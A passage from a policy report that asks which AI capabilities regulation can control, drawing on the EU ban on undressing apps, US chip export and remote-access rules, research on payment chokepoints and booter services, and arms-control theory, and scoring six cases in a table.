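# Which Properties of an AI Capability Make It Controllable by Regulation

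## What it means for regulation to control an AI capability

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) is the body of laws, licences and penalties that governments use to try to limit the harm done by people using AI systems, or by the systems themselves. Much of it targets particular capabilities. A capability here is something people can do with an AI system, such as cloning a voice, writing computer code or turning a holiday photo into a fake nude. Dozens of apps may offer the same capability, so it remains available when an authority shuts one of them down. Laws seem to control some capabilities but not others, and people tend to have strong intuitions about which are which.

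Two rules that took effect in late 2026 are useful to compare. The European Union's ban on undressing apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image, came into force on 2 December. Mantzarlis, with Benjamin Shultz, reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026) that nine of the ten most-visited sites of this kind still opened in Germany and Italy that morning. On 19 November, the United States began to require licences where data centres use advanced AI chips to supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

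The chip rule may well hold better, because advanced chips are expensive physical objects, few companies make them, and a data centre full of them is hard to hide, whereas an undressing site is some files on a rented server. But the November chip rule exists because earlier controls left a gap. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* explains that a Chinese firm that could not legally buy a top Nvidia processor could still rent time on one abroad. That prediction therefore needs an argument, starting with how a capability gets from a chip factory to a person who misuses it.

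### From chip to harm

Building an AI system takes specialised chips and a lot of data, such as text, photographs and video. In training, engineers run the data through the chips while a program repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the system's output is close to what they want. A model is the weights together with the program structure that uses them. Compute is the computing power needed to train or run a model, and engineers measure it in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. In 2024, California legislators used a threshold of 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, to identify the most powerful models.

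A model's weights are a file, and control over the model depends heavily on what the developer does with that file. A developer who keeps it on its own servers and lets customers send requests over the internet can look at those requests, refuse some and close accounts. If the developer publishes the file, the model becomes open-weight, which means anyone can download it, run it on their own machine and alter it without further help from the developer, who cannot recall the copies. Mantzarlis found that at least two undressing sites send users' photos to a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

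Someone then has to turn the model into an app, with an upload button, a menu and a way to pay. The app depends on other businesses. The undressing sites in Mantzarlis's sample relied on Google and on Cloudflare, which carries and protects much of the web's traffic, and the platform behind one of them advertised on Meta. The act comes next, when a user uploads a photo of a classmate or colleague, and the harm follows when the picture spreads around the school or office.

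Lawmakers can regulate at any of these stages, and what a rule can achieve depends on the stage. Early on, there are few people to watch, but rules are imprecise because the chips that train an image generator also train a system that reads X-rays. At the training stage, California's SB 1047 would have required developers of models above its threshold to write safety plans and take reasonable care against catastrophic harms, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. A government could also forbid or license the release of weights, but it would have to act before the release, because nothing it does afterwards affects the copies people have already downloaded.

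Rules that apply later in the chain can be far more precise, but the number of people they must reach grows from a handful of firms to potentially every internet user. The EU ban, which applies at this end, covers putting an undressing system on the market, putting it into service and using it, according to the text reproduced in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Fines run up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, proposes adding duties for app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain name registrars. At the last stage, once the picture exists, new American and British rules require platforms to remove it within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline.

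A rule can control a capability by preventing its use or by punishing it. It prevents use when it takes away the means, or makes the capability hard enough to use that most people give up. It punishes use when it leaves the means available and the authorities pursue the person who used them. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an older example. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have restricted the means by making it a crime to put any description of bomb-making on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime with their instructions.

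Punishment and prevention overlap more than that example suggests. Punishment prevents some acts by deterring offenders who expect to be caught. A fine on a company can also keep users from committing the act. Under the EU ban, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* summary, providers may sell such systems only with adequate technical safeguards against forbidden images. If the threat of a fine leads a provider to add effective safeguards, its system won't make those images for users.

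### What "controllable" means

In this report, a capability is controllable when a rule can substantially reduce its harmful use with the money and powers a government actually has. A state that inspected every laptop every week could probably suppress most home-made fakes, but that would not show that fakes are easy to regulate, because the definition excludes measures beyond a government's actual means. Controllability is a matter of degree, so it is usually better to ask how much a ban would reduce harmful use than whether a capability can be banned.

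Closing sites reduces harmful use by less than the sites' share of users, because some users switch to other suppliers. Suppose a rule shuts the sites that serve 80 of every 100 users. If half of those 80 find another supplier, harmful use falls by 40 per cent. If all 80 do, it does not fall at all, although the authority can truthfully report many closures. This is why Shultz and colleagues want the EU to measure success "by prevention, not takedowns".

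Measuring prevention is harder. For undressing apps there is at least a baseline, because the ten sites drew 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026, according to the traffic estimates Mantzarlis used. A sharp drop over the coming months would be evidence that the ban works, though imperfect evidence. Not every visit produces a picture, and a user who switches to a downloaded model at home is no longer counted but does the same harm as before.

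People often confuse whether a rule can control a capability with whether the rule is desirable. In the 1990s the US government imposed export controls on encryption software, proposed that the state should have a back door into private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan cite this episode to argue that such restrictions can be a mistake, because encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible. Their argument is about desirability, which is separate from whether the controls could ever have kept encryption away from criminals. The better evidence on that question may be that protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts, since a program that short is hard to control with export licences.

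Whether a rule is politically feasible is also a separate question from whether it would control a capability. The veto of SB 1047 ended that bill, but it is no evidence about whether the bill's duties would have worked on the few large companies they covered. Similarly, Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that restrictions on AI companies tempt politicians partly because they put the burden on the firms that create the risk, and because a president can impose them alone. Those reasons help explain why a rule gets made, but they have little to do with whether it reduces harmful use.

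A rule can also go unenforced. When the EU ban took effect, Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce it, according to Grüne (2026), the Austrian Green party. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) noted that Ireland, where many technology giants have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office just five months before. "A ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras," the Austrian Green MEP Lena Schilling said. Her complaint is fair, but a count of websites on the first day cannot distinguish enforcement that has not begun from enforcement that cannot succeed. By then, the European Commission had sent formal requests for information to Apple, Google and Meta, and one of the ten sites, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline.

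### Leaving the tool alone

Rather than put most of the effort into controlling the tool, some researchers would punish the people who do harm and spend the rest of the money on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Narayanan and Kapoor set out this position in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated it in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI a transformative technology, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and name resilience as the most neglected defence.

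The fullest argument is in the earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which compares AI with nuclear weapons. Controls on nuclear weapons were enormously expensive, but governments could more or less enforce them because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI. The techniques are public, rival states catch up within months, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. To stop the spread anyway, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then remote access to closed ones, then perhaps the movement of researchers. If a single technical advance then made training much cheaper, all these restrictions would fail at once, and society would have no other defenses ready. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that modest measures, such as testing models before release, can give defenders more time.

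Their best evidence comes from computer security. Worms spread across the early internet, and at one point teenagers could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline. The response was to pay people who reported flaws, improve browsers and operating systems, and patch faster, while access to computers stayed open. Automated tools that find software flaws far faster than people do have been free to download for years. They ended up being used mainly by defenders, who had better access to the systems under test.

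The objection is that this works only where the damage can be repaired and defenders gain from the same tool. A company can use a flaw-finder to help fix its own software, but a woman whose face is in a fake sexual video gets no protection from owning an undressing app. A court or platform can't fully undo the harm either, because removing one copy leaves the others in place and people have already watched the video. Shultz and colleagues similarly complain that EU law, as it stood in October 2026, applied only after the harm was done and relied on victims to find and report the images. Their audit found 46 women members of the European Parliament, about one in six, who were depicted in such material or whose names led to it. Eight of them appeared in manipulated images that were still online. The objection is even stronger for a lethal pathogen, because the people it kills cannot adapt afterwards.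 The journalist Derek Thompson challenges the resilience camp on different grounds, arguing that AI's dangers emerge unforeseen, even by its developers, and so justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may sell.

Both sides of this dispute accept that somebody should stop some acts in advance, but they disagree about where to intervene. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These are preventive controls on the laboratory's supply chain instead of the model's. Shultz and colleagues want pressure on payment firms and hosts as well as on the app. For fake sexual images, the resilience argument seems to be right that the models will stay available, but it seems to lack a remedy, because there is no downstream step like buying a pathogen at which to intervene.

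### Models, uses or companies

Lawmakers must also decide what triggers a rule, and they usually pick a kind of model, use or company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses the faults of each for frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time.

A rule about models needs a measurable feature to trigger it, and so far that has been training compute. Compute is only a proxy for danger, and it can become inaccurate. In September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Part of its strength came from compute used while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out. It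 is also unclear how to count training operations, for instance whether a run that crashes and restarts should count twice, and developers have a reason to prefer whichever answer keeps them under the threshold. Some dangers, such as an employee stealing a valuable algorithm, do not come from any particular model.

Rules about uses avoid this and are the natural choice for narrow, recognisable harms. The EU ban is largely a rule of this kind. Such rules work badly when they define the use vaguely. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system made decisions that could materially affect someone's access to services or work. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that, read literally, it could have obliged a small business to write an impact assessment for posting a job advert on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the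 advert. Rules about uses also come too late to prevent flaws that training has built into a model and that its users cannot detect.

Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore prefer to regulate the company. Their sample trigger is spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. A spending figure is easier to check than a count of operations, and it exempts small firms. American law already regulates many banks and insurers at the company level, because their products change quickly and a failure in the firm can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. A drug, by contrast, stays the same after it leaves the factory, so the law can examine drugs one product at a time.

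The approach suits American companies that build frontier systems, because they have a great deal to lose. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are five to ten of them. They do not offer the approach as an answer to fraud or child abuse images, which they point out are already illegal. It would do little to control an undressing site whose operator has little more than a domain name, a payment account and a copy of someone else's model weights.

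## The properties thought to make a capability controllable

An undressing site depends on the people who supply its domain name, payment account and model, some of whom could refuse. How much a rule can gain from this dependence depends on the capability, and several fields have studied the properties that matter. AI governance researchers have concentrated on chips, and computer security researchers on the businesses that online criminals rely on. Scholars of international relations have concentrated on weapons, for which Sean Watts has drawn up criteria, as have Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth.

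Six properties cover the AI cases well enough. Each needs a test question that someone could answer about any capability without knowing whether regulating it has worked, because once a rule has worked or failed, it is easy to find a property that seems to explain why.

### Compute

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these for a government to control.

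Large-scale training is hard to hide. It takes thousands of specialised chips in a single cluster, in a building that can cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars and need permits and a large power supply. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres of the size used to train GPT-4 existed in 2023. Compute is also excludable, meaning that someone can stop others from having it. Anyone who wants to use a chip must own or rent it, and whoever holds it can cut off the network or the power. Inspectors can measure compute by counting chips and looking up how many operations each performs per second. Finally, very few companies supply it. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre chips at the time. ASML's machines took decades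 and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer cannot replace them quickly.

Sastry and colleagues also score the other ingredients on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration of supply. Compute scores high on all four. Algorithms score low on detectability and excludability. A finished model scores low on detectability, medium on excludability and high on concentration. The authors assigned these scores by judgement, and several of them worked at OpenAI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same work, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues say it is healthy to be suspicious for that reason.

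The argument covers only capabilities that need a lot of compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took under 10^23 operations to train, roughly a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. Heim and colleagues point out that a limit low enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch harmless ones. Efficiency gains also keep lowering the compute needed for any given ability. Finding a data centre does not reveal what its customers are running, unless the owner monitors and reports it.

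The compute that matters in each case is what a wrongdoer needs today, given what is already public. Training an image generator from scratch may be expensive, but someone who starts from a free one needs only enough compute to run it. So the question is whether the harmful use takes more compute than an individual or a small firm can get.

### Copies of the weights

Only one person at a time can use a chip's full capacity, but many people can use the same file at once because they can copy and share it at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues call this the copy problem, a term they take from others. Their example is the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, a method of encryption.

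Nobody can recall published weights, so a mistaken release is permanent, whereas a government that sets its chip controls too loosely can tighten them later. Running a model takes much less compute than training it, and Sastry and colleagues think it is extremely difficult to detect which computers are running a copy. Keeping weights private helps only if nobody steals them, and the most likely thieves, criminal enterprises and hostile states, are also the least deterred by legal penalties.

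How much control regulators lose when a model's weights are released depends on the harm. Some harms need only a fixed level of ability. A fake nude that fooled people two years ago would still fool them, so a single good-enough public model can end control permanently. Other harms require staying ahead of defenders. Someone who breaks into computers competes with defenders who also use AI, so an old public model becomes less dangerous as the defenders improve. Heim and colleagues draw this distinction between absolute and relative capability when they discuss how long compute controls can last, and it seems to apply equally well to weights. The size of the model also matters, because most users of a model too big for a home computer will depend on a hosting company, which a regulator may be able to reach.

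How well regulation can control a capability is thought to depend partly on whether anyone can download a model that is already good enough for the harmful use and run it on hardware they can get.

### Chokepoints

A chokepoint actor is a company or other body that much of a capability's use must pass through and that can cut off that use. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked the general legal question of when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. Accountants whose clients commit fraud are a standard example.

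Enlisting a third party to stop misconduct makes sense under four conditions. Penalties on the wrongdoers must be too weak to deter them, since otherwise the law could rely on those penalties. The third party must have too little reason to step in on its own, because a firm that loses money from the misconduct will fight it anyway. It must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, even when the wrongdoer looks for a more accommodating firm. And it must be able to recognise the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

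Shopping around is probably what defeats most gatekeepers online. The best evidence of how easy it is comes from research on shops that use spam emails to sell unlicensed medicines, fake luxury watches and pirated software. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues gathered nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010 and sent automated browsers to the sites behind them. They traced the shops to 45 sales programmes, which run the shops and pay spammers a commission. They then attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards. Banks authorised 76, and the records showed which bank had taken the money for each shop.

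Three banks handled the payments for over 95 per cent of the goods that the spam advertised. Other parts of the business were also fairly concentrated, and a single Russian company had registered almost 40 per cent of the advertised domains. The banks made a better target because they were much harder to replace. A new domain cost under a dollar in bulk, and renting a server cost as little as $30 a month. A merchant account, which lets a shop take cards, took days or weeks to arrange, and the provider charged set-up fees and kept a share of revenue as security. The researchers found no provider that would open even an account through a middleman in under five days. They kept placing orders for four more months and saw only one new bank among those the shops used.

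This prediction about what would happen if someone put pressure on the banks was tested almost at once. Companies whose products the shops were copying began making test purchases and complaining to the card networks, which can fine a bank or take away its right to serve merchants. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) made 429 successful purchases from 40 programmes over two years and matched them against the dates of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the shop stopped using the account within 30 days of the complaint.

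Complaints usually did not close the shops, which often moved to another bank. Of the 48 accounts that fell out of use after a complaint, 69 per cent were replaced by an account at a different bank, compared with 45 per cent of the 185 that fell out of use without one. The researchers lost the ability to buy anything in only 21 per cent of cases after a complaint, nearly the same as the 18 per cent without one. For pharmacies, the figure was slightly lower after a complaint, at 13 per cent against 18. A complaint could still cost a shop a lot of money, in many cases over $1 million in forfeited security.

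It worked much better against pirated software. The researchers could buy nothing after 6 of the 16 accounts that drew complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 that did not. Those numbers are small, but the operators' messages support the same conclusion. One programme told its sellers in November 2011 that it was closing until it could find a new bank, and participants on Russian-language forums declared the trade finished. McCoy and colleagues credit the manufacturer's persistence. It pursued every software programme and then each new account, so even banks that specialise in risky clients had no reason to accept these programmes.

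The pharmacies had a larger and more profitable business to protect, and they adapted. Some demanded photo identification from new customers to keep investigators out, though one seller reported that only about 10 per cent of orders then went through. Others switched from brand names to generic ones, hoping to leave brand owners no grounds for complaint, or told the bank that they sold cosmetics or groceries. In 2010 close to 90 per cent of pharmacy transactions carried the correct code for the type of business, but two years later nearly 70 per cent carried a false one. McCoy (2016) described in a talk how payment middlemen came to share blacklists to filter out test purchases, which investigators need to identify the bank to complain to.

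Booters, services that flood websites with traffic for a fee to knock them offline, allow a comparison between two kinds of chokepoint. Between 2014 and 2016, researchers and law enforcement got PayPal to cut off some of them. *Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy) uses leaked records from vDOS, one of the larger booters, which earned over $597,000 in two years. Its revenue peaked at over $42,000 a month just before PayPal acted and fell to just over $20,000 in its last full month, according to Krebs on Security (2017). vDOS also accepted Bitcoin, but *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy) found that customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch to it. Some may have gone to a rival booter, so the number of attacks probably fell by less than half.

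Seizing domains achieved less. In December 2022 American authorities, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 booter domains. *Assessing the Aftermath*, by Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, found that over half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day. The revived sites drew 80 to 90 per cent less traffic than before, but attacks worldwide fell by only 20 to 40 per cent, for about six weeks at most. A second wave of seizures in May 2023 had hardly any effect on the number of attacks.

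A chokepoint's effectiveness depends on how much of the harmful use passes through a few firms and how long the people they cut off would take to find a substitute.

### A simple calculation

These quantities fit into one formula:

reduction in use = share passing through the chokepoint × fraction cut off × (1 − displacement)

Displacement is the share of users cut off at one source who find another. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 per cent of an app's users pay through the card networks, the networks block 75 per cent of those users, and 40 per cent of the blocked users find another way to pay. Use falls by 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.6, or 36 per cent.

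Because the factors multiply, one low value keeps the whole reduction small. If 90 per cent of the blocked users find another way, the reduction is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.1, or 6 per cent. At a chokepoint that carries a tenth of the use, even perfect enforcement cannot reduce use by more than 10 per cent. Combining measures helps. If a second measure of the same strength removed 36 per cent of the remaining use, the total reduction would be 59 per cent. That assumes people who got past the first measure are no better than anyone else at getting past the second, which is doubtful.

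The factors also influence each other. The pirated software programmes had trouble moving because the manufacturer attacked all of them at once, so cutting off a higher fraction can itself reduce displacement. Displacement can also grow over time. Judging by the number of attacks, it was partial among booter users in the first weeks and nearly complete after six. The formula also treats all uses alike, but the people who make the effort to find another source may be the most determined to do harm, so a 36 per cent drop in fake nudes could leave nearly all the stalkers still making them.

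### Detectability of use

Detectability of use is how easily an authority can find both a use of the capability and the person responsible. An authority may know that something happened without knowing who did it. For example, when a fake nude circulates around a school, everyone there knows about it, but the picture may carry no trace of who made it.

Sellers are much easier to find than users, because a seller needs strangers to find the shop. The spam shops advertised worldwide, and McCoy and colleagues calculate that an order costing a few tens of dollars was enough to identify part of a shop's payment arrangements and get them closed within weeks. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home has no customers, advertising or merchant account.

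Users who can be found may still go unpunished. Using a booter is a crime in many countries, but police tend to pursue the operators because they believe most users are minors and think prevention is more appropriate. Police may still benefit from letting users know they can be found. Vu and colleagues describe an earlier British campaign that spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped.

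A capability is thought to be easier to control if the police, starting from one victim's complaint, could find the person responsible without searching the devices of people they have no reason to suspect.

### Telling forbidden use from permitted use

Nearly every technology that governments want to restrict also has legitimate uses, so the label "dual use" does not separate technologies that are easy to control from those that are hard to control. *Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, uses two dimensions of dual use to explain which weapons states manage to limit by treaty. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Long-range rockets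 have a few narrow uses, while ships have many.

Each dimension creates a different problem. If two uses look alike, inspectors must look more closely to tell them apart. If the technology is widespread, close inspection reveals a lot that is unrelated to the inspection. For example, an inspector who enters a shipyard to count battleships also sees the other vessels there.

Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in the modern era. States reached agreements on long-range missiles, which are recognisable and have few uses. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the industry is narrow, so states could accept intrusive inspections. Aircraft and warships are widespread but recognisable enough to observe from a distance. States almost never reached agreements on technologies that were widespread and whose military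 and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, such as drones, cyber weapons and space systems. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the dead zone. They examine the effect of technology with other things equal and do not claim that it alone decides the outcome.

The theory is about treaties, but it also applies to domestic law, except that close inspection exposes private messages and business data instead of military secrets. The more widespread a tool is, the more legitimate use a rule will hinder. The same voice-cloning program can narrate an audiobook in an author's voice, with permission, or imitate the author in a scam call to their mother, and nothing in the program differs between the two. Whether an inspector can tell harmful uses from legitimate ones also depends on where the inspector looks. An undressing site describes its purpose on its front page, but the image model behind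 it may be a general photo editor.

A capability is thought to be easier to control when an inspector can tell forbidden uses from permitted ones without examining much of other people's legitimate activity.

### Reach and willingness

A regulator can enforce a rule only on people within its jurisdiction. The banks behind the spam shops were in countries such as Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts, and Levchenko and colleagues doubted that selling the goods was even illegal in all of them. Pressing each bank would probably take longer than a shop needs to open a new account. Because the customers were mostly Western, they proposed that American banks that issue credit cards refuse to settle certain payments to a list of these banks, as they had already done for some online gambling.

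An authority that cannot reach an offender may still reach a company the offender depends on. American providers such as Cloudflare and Namecheap helped suspend the booter domains and redirect their visitors to a police page. This approach has limits. Sastry and colleagues note that rules restricting access to information in general may handicap law-abiding and domestic users while foreigners and criminals keep using it.

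Firms vary in their willingness to act, even when an authority can reach them. In February 2011 one Latvian bank closed virtually all its accounts of this kind, and its parent company then told the press that it had dropped a customer engaged in spam. Other banks kept taking such business. Unlike banks, governments have no card network above them that can fine or exclude them, so a rule about what governments may do depends largely on their consent.

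Whether a capability can be controlled depends partly on whether the regulator has power over those who must obey, and whether they have enough to lose to make them comply.

### Is controllability found or made?

One objection to this list is that the properties on it are partly the result of decisions, not natural facts. Weights are public because a company chose to publish them. Pharmacies found it harder to get card payments processed after June 2011 because Visa had classified them as high risk and required banks that signed up new high-risk merchants to hold at least $100 million in equity capital. Chips could also become easier to control. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry, and Heim and colleagues consider chips that could connect at high speed to only a small number of others, which would make large training clusters harder to build. Calling a capability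 uncontrollable may therefore only be an excuse for a government that has not tried to control it.

As the objection says, a score needs a date and could change, but policy has to work with what exists now. Visa's new rules had an effect because card networks already carried over 95 per cent of the revenue at a large online pharmacy that McCoy had studied, and because Visa already had contracts with the banks. Web hosting has no equivalent, since there are thousands of providers and no central body that can expel them. Heim's special chips did not exist when he and his colleagues described them, and a government that wanted them would have to pay for their development and then wait for existing chips to wear out. Under a definition that counts cost and available powers, chips are therefore somewhat less controllable now than they might one day be. Some changes also cannot be reversed, such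 as the release of weights. Offenders make changes too, as the pharmacies did when they dropped brand names.

### Five intuitions

People who predict whether a law will work usually rely on one of these properties at a time. Five such intuitions are common enough to test:

- (A) Heavy compute needs make a capability controllable. Sastry and colleagues make the fullest case for this, mainly for developing frontier models and for large-scale use.
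- (B) Public weights make a capability uncontrollable. Sastry and colleagues support this with the copy problem. Kapoor and Narayanan reach a similar view from the other side, since they think stopping the spread of AI would take ever more drastic restrictions.
- (C) A few intermediaries are enough. Levchenko and colleagues come closest when they suggest that payments may allow "a truly effective intervention". Shultz and colleagues hope for something similar with undressing sites.
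- (D) Visible use can be punished. Heim and colleagues think penalties after the event are likely to suit many AI harms, especially misuse, except where the harm is too large for anyone to compensate.
- (E) States' weapons are easier to control than apps anyone can download. This draws on nuclear weapons, where governments did more or less enforce controls. Vaynman and Volpe give a reason to doubt it for drones.

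The intuitions conflict on several of the six cases. An undressing app can run on public weights, which puts it beyond control under (B), but it needs hosts, advertisers and payment firms, and under (C) that dependence should make it possible to stop. A large open-weight language model seems controllable under (A), because training it takes a lot of compute, but not under (B), because its weights are public.

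### Predictions from the properties alone

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because the properties affect control in different ways. Scarce compute, private weights and chokepoints all make it possible to withhold what users need, and one strong barrier is enough if every user has to pass it. Detectability matters mostly for punishing violations. Distinguishability determines how much legitimate use a rule would restrict, and without reach nobody has to obey the rule. The predictions therefore depend mainly on whether there is a barrier that users cannot get around and somebody within reach who can operate it.

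Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X, scores well on this test even though making a fake image takes little compute. The same business runs the model, the app and the platform where the pictures appear, so it can refuse requests and see who made them. The score covers only what people make with Grok, and someone whose request is refused can still go to an undressing site. Voice cloning scores badly because free models are good enough and a fraudulent phone call leaves the police few leads. The scores for language models apply after release, when the developer's compute no longer matters much.

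Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a further human decision. The software that recognises a target can fit on a small drone. Wreckage may show that a drone was there, but seldom whether a person approved the strike. The states that would have to obey a ban are the ones that want the weapons. Given these properties, intuition (E) looks wrong.

In the table, "yes" always favours control. The scores ignore existing laws and their results.

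| Case | Harmful use needs heavy compute | Adequate weights are private | Few intermediaries, hard to replace | Authorities can find the use and the user | Forbidden use is easy to tell apart | Those who must obey are within reach | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training of frontier models | Yes | Yes, until release or theft | Yes | Partly: the site, less so the task | Partly | Partly: rival states are not | Largely controllable |
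| Face-swap and undressing apps | No | No | Partly | Partly: sellers, seldom users | Yes for the apps, no for the models | Partly | Partly controllable: fewer casual users, little effect on determined ones |
| Sexual deepfakes made with Grok | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Largely controllable |
| Voice cloning | No | No | Partly | Seldom | No | Seldom | Hardly controllable |
| Open-weight language models | No, once released | No | No | No | No | Partly: developers, not users | Hardly controllable after release |
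| Autonomous weapons | No | Partly | No | Partly: the weapon, not its autonomy | No | No, without consent | Hardly controllable |

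## Computing power for training frontier models

Of the six cases, training frontier models scores best on the properties, so if a government can restrict any AI capability, it should be able to restrict this one. The United States has tried to do so since October 2022, when it began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. The chip rules are meant to keep some countries from training frontier models at all. More recently, the EU and some American states have imposed safety duties on companies that carry out very large training runs, without prohibiting the training.

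### Who can refuse whom

Nvidia designs most AI chips. It has no chip factories, so it pays TSMC to print the designs onto silicon with ASML's machines. Server makers build the finished chips into racks. Data-centre companies buy the racks and either train models on them or rent them out as cloud computing.

Every company in the chip supply chain can refuse a customer. Export restrictions already forbid ASML to sell its most advanced lithography machines to Chinese chip factories. This restriction is probably the hardest to get around, since no other company makes the machines, but analysts disagree about how far it has held China back. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites one who thinks Chinese chipmaking is generations behind in some key areas, and another who thinks China's latest chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs.

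A Chinese firm that can design its own chip doesn't need Nvidia if TSMC will make the chip, but TSMC can refuse. Under American rules, a factory must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip, and according to Morrison Foerster, a rule of November 2026 left factories fewer ways to rebut that presumption. Samsung and Intel were the only other companies making leading-edge chips in 2023, so a designer that TSMC refuses has few alternatives.

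Nvidia can refuse to sell chips to a buyer, but after a sale it has to trust the buyer not to pass them on. A cloud company keeps the chips, so it can cut off a customer at any time, even in the middle of a training run.

### Chip rules that tightened and loosened

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the US export rules for chips. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the buyer is in another country. BIS reminded exporters of this requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026).

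The Biden administration's last attempt, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was much broader. It added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models and sorted countries into three tiers. According to Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), most countries fell into the middle tier and could import only 50,000 advanced chips a year unless the buyers met demanding security requirements. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and formally withdrew most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

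In January 2026 BIS also loosened the controls on China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has officials review applications to export certain chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming denial. According to the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to American customers, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. Chips that reach China under such a licence are not evidence that the controls leak, because the American government approved their sale.

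Remote use was the larger gap. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent as many chips abroad as they liked until the rule of 19 November 2026.

Under that rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre supplying more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The unit combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The rule also applies when a data centre that already owns the chips changes their use, and operators that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Separately,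 exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are largely exempt.

The limit works out at about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a leading model of 2023, each of which counts for roughly 15,800 units. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. If the chips sustain 40 per cent of that speed, 760 of them perform just under 10^25 operations in a year, so a customer just below the limit would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26. This is a tight limit on frontier training, but it applies separately to each data centre or group of linked ones. A customer might therefore rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators and try to train across all of them. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion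 parameters this way, over ordinary internet connections between continents. It is unclear whether the method can keep up with the frontier.

### Laws that count operations

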